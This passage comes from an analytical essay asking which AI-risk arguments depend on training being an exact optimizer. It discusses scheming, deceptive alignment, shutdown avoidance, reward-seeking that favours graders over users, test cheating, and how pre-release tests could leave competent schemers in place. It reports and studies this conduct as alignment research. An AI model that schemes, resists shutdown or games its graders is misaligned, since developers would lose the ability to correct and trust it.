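| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Early training improves both the proxy and true utility. Moving from 9 to 9.99 adds only 0.1 to the proxy but lowers true utility by 4.5. An optimizer that stops short avoids the worst of this loss, but the proxy alone isn't enough to find a good stopping point.

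Wang and colleagues encountered a practical version of the problem when they measured the gap between the reward model's scores and those of stronger judges. Their forecasts ranked the reward edits by their effect on this gap over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Real upgrades of the reward model kept their order through step 200, but the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed by then, so a short test run can favor the wrong reward.

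*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks when a flawed objective leads to catastrophe. It assumes an agent that knows its environment and executes the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper defines two baselines. The first is the performance of the best policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. The second is the performance of an agent that maximizes the best reward function chosen without that information. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot maximizing a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce strange images.

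Under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe, because a safe objective would need an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. Random or simple behavior is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and can also produce valuable outcomes.

The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes and doesn't show that training produces one. Its rule for breaking ties also leaves out implicit bias. When several policies earn the same proxy reward, the agent takes the one whose outcomes come first in a fixed list. A real training method might instead favor behavior close to the starting model's, which could be much safer. But that would help only with ties. The danger the theorem describes remains if the catastrophic policy earns strictly more and the agent can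 find it.

### Power-seeking without optimality

Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that for most reward functions, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to keep their options open. In a simple example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes gets a random value from the same distribution, an optimal agent stays on for three quarters of goals.

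The result in this example depends little on optimality. Averaged over goals, an agent that chooses better outcomes more often, but not always, also stays on 75% of the time, because no outcome has an advantage over the others. Turner and Tadepalli extended the theory in 2022 to decision rules that are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing the goal can redirect the choice from one outcome to another. Many imperfect decision rules are retargetable, but a fixed habit of shutting down on request is not, because it doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

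Krakovna and Kramár (2023) applied the argument to trained agents. They assumed that an agent learns a random goal from among those consistent with the rewards seen in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown when given that choice in a new situation.

That moves the difficulty from optimization to the random draw of goals. Training doesn't choose goals at random, because the starting model, the data and the update rule make some goals easier to reach than others. If training made the goal that favors shutting down nine times as likely as each of the other three, the agent in the tiny example would shut down 75% of the time. A training method could also have the opposite bias and make power-seeking more common than the theorem suggests. The theorem is a reason to look for power-seeking in trained models, but it can't be used to estimate how likely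 power-seeking is.

### Turner's argument about reward

Turner also wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), one of the best-known critiques of arguments that assume an exact optimizer. The essay calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A trash-collecting robot of this kind would rather press its own reward button than pick up trash.

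The essay claims that reinforcement learning won't usually produce agents that value reward above everything else, and that reward shouldn't be understood as a statement of what is good. In training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. For example, if a robot was thinking about trash when it earned a reward, training strengthens its thoughts about trash.

Some reinforcement learning methods provably converge to an optimal policy, but Turner argues that the proofs require the agent to try, or at least account for, every option. An agent covered by such a theorem would eventually cross the world to take drugs if they were rewarding enough. A real agent never tries most of the available actions, so training can't reinforce them.

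Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward, in response to the common objection that training selects for reward and so should select agents that want reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, the same training favors wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting red things. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about that.

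Underspecification also applies to motives. It supports the claim that high reward doesn't imply a desire for reward, but doesn't show that such a desire is unlikely.

### More training, and other replies

The reward optimizer may just take longer to appear. In the softmax models discussed earlier, exact gradients eventually favor any behavior that earns strictly more reward, but how long this takes depends heavily on the update rule.

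Suppose the robot presses its reward button with a probability of one in a billion, and pressing it earns 1 more reward than picking up trash. With one logit per action and exact gradients, natural policy gradient raises the log-odds of pressing at a constant rate, so pressing reaches 50% when the step size times the number of steps is about 21. Plain policy gradient scales each update by the action's current probability, so that product must reach about 500 million. Both methods have the same optimum, but a run long enough for natural policy gradient to reach 50% would leave the policy almost unchanged under plain policy gradient.

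In practice, training can directly reinforce only the behaviors that a model samples. In a run of ten million attempts, there is only about a 1% chance that the robot ever presses the button. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning certain cheats for this reason. More training therefore brings a model closer to the optimum only among behaviors that it samples, or that become more likely as a side effect of other updates. When two motives earn the same reward, more training need not favor reward-seeking.

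*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply from the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that plans by predicting the reward of each action and choosing the highest does optimize predicted reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods without such planning, including PPO and REINFORCE. GRPO is closely related to both, so Turner's argument still covers most of the training described here.

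Language models raise a harder problem for Turner's argument. His robot starts with no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. Turner said in 2022 that he had not analyzed this case, and he has since dropped the claim that thoughts about reward would arrive too late to become important. He also allowed in the original essay that a broad set of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward in all of them, which is close to the prediction that varied training favors reward-seeking.

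The growth of reward-seeking during the o3 run shows that a model can come to favor its grader over its users and developers. This doesn't refute Turner's main prediction, because a model can favor its grader's preferences without pressing a reward button at the expense of the task. Even if Turner is right, models are no less likely to cheat on tests, because training can reinforce a hard-coded answer that passes the tests even when the model never thinks about reward.

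### Learned goals and deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) addresses what determines a model's goals if reward doesn't. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model that must handle many different inputs may do better by searching for a good answer than by memorizing one for every case. Hubinger and colleagues call a model that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer. Its own objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data.

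A mesa-optimizer that understands its situation might behave well during training to keep its objective from being changed, which is called deceptive alignment. A model that does this perfectly gets the same training score as one that shares the developers' aims.

An exact optimizer of the training objective would not favor either of those two models, so the argument doesn't depend on training being exact. It does require a trained model that pursues its own objective competently enough to hide that objective. Whether training produces such a model depends on optimizer dynamics.

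### Counting and simplicity

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) estimates how likely a model is to scheme, which it defines as trying to perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith argues that performing well may be a good way to gain power, which is useful for a very wide range of goals, whereas the goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals and an understanding of its situation, trained with the standard methods of the time.

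Training could produce a schemer by accident, if the model acquires a long-term goal early and pursuing that goal happens to score well. It could also turn an existing model into a schemer because this is the easiest way to raise its score. Carlsmith notes that this second route may be hard for gradient training, which changes weights in small steps that each normally have to improve performance. A model halfway between honest behavior and effective scheming might do worse than either. Gradient descent might therefore never reach scheming, even where an exact optimizer could jump straight to it.

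Carlsmith gives little independent weight to the related argument that training prefers simple goals and that some schemer's goal is likely to be very simple. Both schemers and non-schemers need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a simpler goal may give schemers little advantage. Schemers must also do extra reasoning about why good performance serves their goals. He guesses that the burden of this reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

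Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same kind of counting gives absurd predictions about ordinary neural networks. If a network has learned to classify its training images into ten classes, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways it could label 1,000 new images. If all were equally likely, we would expect an accuracy of about 10%, yet networks trained on handwritten digits usually get well over 90% right. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing is known to favor one of them.

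Defenders of counting arguments have replied that one should count settings of the weights rather than ways of behaving. A rule that generalizes well may correspond to far more settings than a rule that fails on new images. That would explain why trained networks generalize, but it also means that a counting argument about goals has to estimate how many weight settings lead to each goal. Others pointed out that researchers spent decades developing methods that avoid overfitting but have no comparable record of avoiding scheming.

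Even a count of weight settings doesn't describe what gradient descent does. In the two-weight example, infinitely many models fit the data, but gradient descent always reaches the same one from a given starting point.

The chance that training produces a schemer depends on how many schemers' goals earn full reward and on how easily training reaches each goal, which can't be worked out from the count or the objective. If 1,000 schemers' goals and one honest goal all earn full reward, and training is equally likely to reach each, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. If a schemer's extra reasoning makes training 10,000 times less likely to reach each schemer's goal than the honest one, the chance falls to about 9%.

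Belrose and Pope's objection therefore works against a literal counting argument but is much weaker against Carlsmith's overall position, because he had already warned that counting can neglect the selection pressures in training. His 25% estimate reflects a judgment about those pressures, and experiments could raise or lower it.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines these ideas by weighing how strongly training selects each motivation against how likely that motivation was to begin with. If reward is the only thing that determines selection, three kinds of motivation can do as well as possible:

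- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over the deployed model's behavior, for its own sake.
- Schemers want something that such influence would help them get later.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a reward model in another, that together earn full reward.

The model that developers intend may not maximize the reward. If a coding reward includes faulty tests that correct code fails, a model that writes only correct code will get less reward than one that passes every test, so an exact optimizer would never return the intended model.

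Real training might end before the motivation that earns the most reward becomes dominant. Suppose 99% of a model's responses come from the intended motivation and 1% from reward-seeking, which earns 0.02 more on average. Under natural policy gradient with fixed rewards, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise by 0.02 per unit of training time, so reward-seeking takes about 230 units to reach half of all responses. After a shorter run, the intended motivation would still produce most responses.

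The post compares selection to updating a belief, with prior odds that come from sources such as pretraining, simplicity, and the number of different goals that would lead to scheming. Speed instead favors models that simply pursue reward, because they can skip the reasoning about why reward serves a distant goal. Some of these influences may fade as training continues. For instance, a schemer that only pursues reward during training might lose its original goal and become a reward-seeker.

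Developers also test models and choose which to release. A test could offer high reward for obviously harmful behavior. A pure reward-seeker should accept and reveal itself, but a schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. Repeated testing can therefore remove reward-seekers and leave competent schemers, even if both had the same training reward.

As its author acknowledges, the behavioral selection model uses a single diagram of what causes selection, which can't capture cases where each update depends on the one before. For example, an AI that gets caught cheating a few times early on may never try a subtler cheat that would have been rewarded. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

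Selection by reward can also favor behavior that doesn't maximize average reward. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe copies of an agent that face the same uncertain conditions, and only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose action A is rewarded in 70% of generations and action B in the rest. A lineage that always chooses A has the highest average reward but dies out the first time B is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run chooses A 70% of the time. This result doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which averages over many prompts at each step.

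In the same model, accumulated experience of following rules makes that behavior harder to undo when later training rewards only the task, though finite memory weakens this effect. An exact optimizer of the later objective would have no memory of earlier training, so the good behavior persists here because of the training history.

### Training as a source of bias

Economists often model a misaligned AI as an agent that chooses the best action for its own payoff, which differs from its designer's by some bias. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) treats the training procedure as determining what the designer believes about that bias. If the procedure is poorly understood, the designer is left with a wide range of possible biases. The designer then chooses rules and incentives that work well given those beliefs.

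Gao and Wolitzky (October 2026) include training in their model. Training updates the agent's bias, and the updated bias generalizes to cases outside the training data. They assume that the agent optimizes exactly when it makes choices, but not that training does.

The training objective alone can't determine how far the removal of a bias generalizes. In the earlier two-weight model of bad medical advice, a general change and a specific one fit the training data equally well but have very different effects elsewhere. Similarly, training could remove a bias from the trained cases and leave some or all of it in others.

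Someone who designs incentives for a trained AI therefore needs to know both how well the AI scored and how training changes its behavior in new cases.

### What each argument needs

| Argument | Where it assumes exact optimization | What survives without it |
|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized optimum | Training reaches π* | The direction of early changes, but not their final size |
| DPO derivation | Training exactly fits unlimited, representative preferences | Preferred responses gain relative to rejected ones, but both can become less likely |
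| Reward gaming | Only in versions about the proxy's best policy | A higher proxy reward can still mean a lower true reward |
| Incomplete proxies and catastrophe | Indefinite optimization, or an agent that finds the best policy for the proxy | The danger of optimizing further, with no safe stopping point known in advance |
| Power-seeking | The agent acts optimally for its goal | The tendency holds for many imperfect agents, if training doesn't favor goals that break the symmetry |
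| Reward as the model's own goal | Training produces the behavior of a perfect reward-maximizer | Reward-seeking is possible, especially if the model already thinks about reward |
| Deceptive alignment | None in training, but the model must pursue its goal competently | The possibility, with a probability that depends on the training path |
| Counting and simplicity | Training reaches full reward, then chooses by number or simplicity of goals | Many goals could lead to scheming, but how easily training reaches them matters as much |
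| Behavioral selection | Only in the claim that the fittest motivations win | Reward shifts the odds set by the starting model |
| Economic models of a biased AI | The AI chooses the best action for its own payoff | Incentives still matter if the AI responds to them, but their effects are less predictable |
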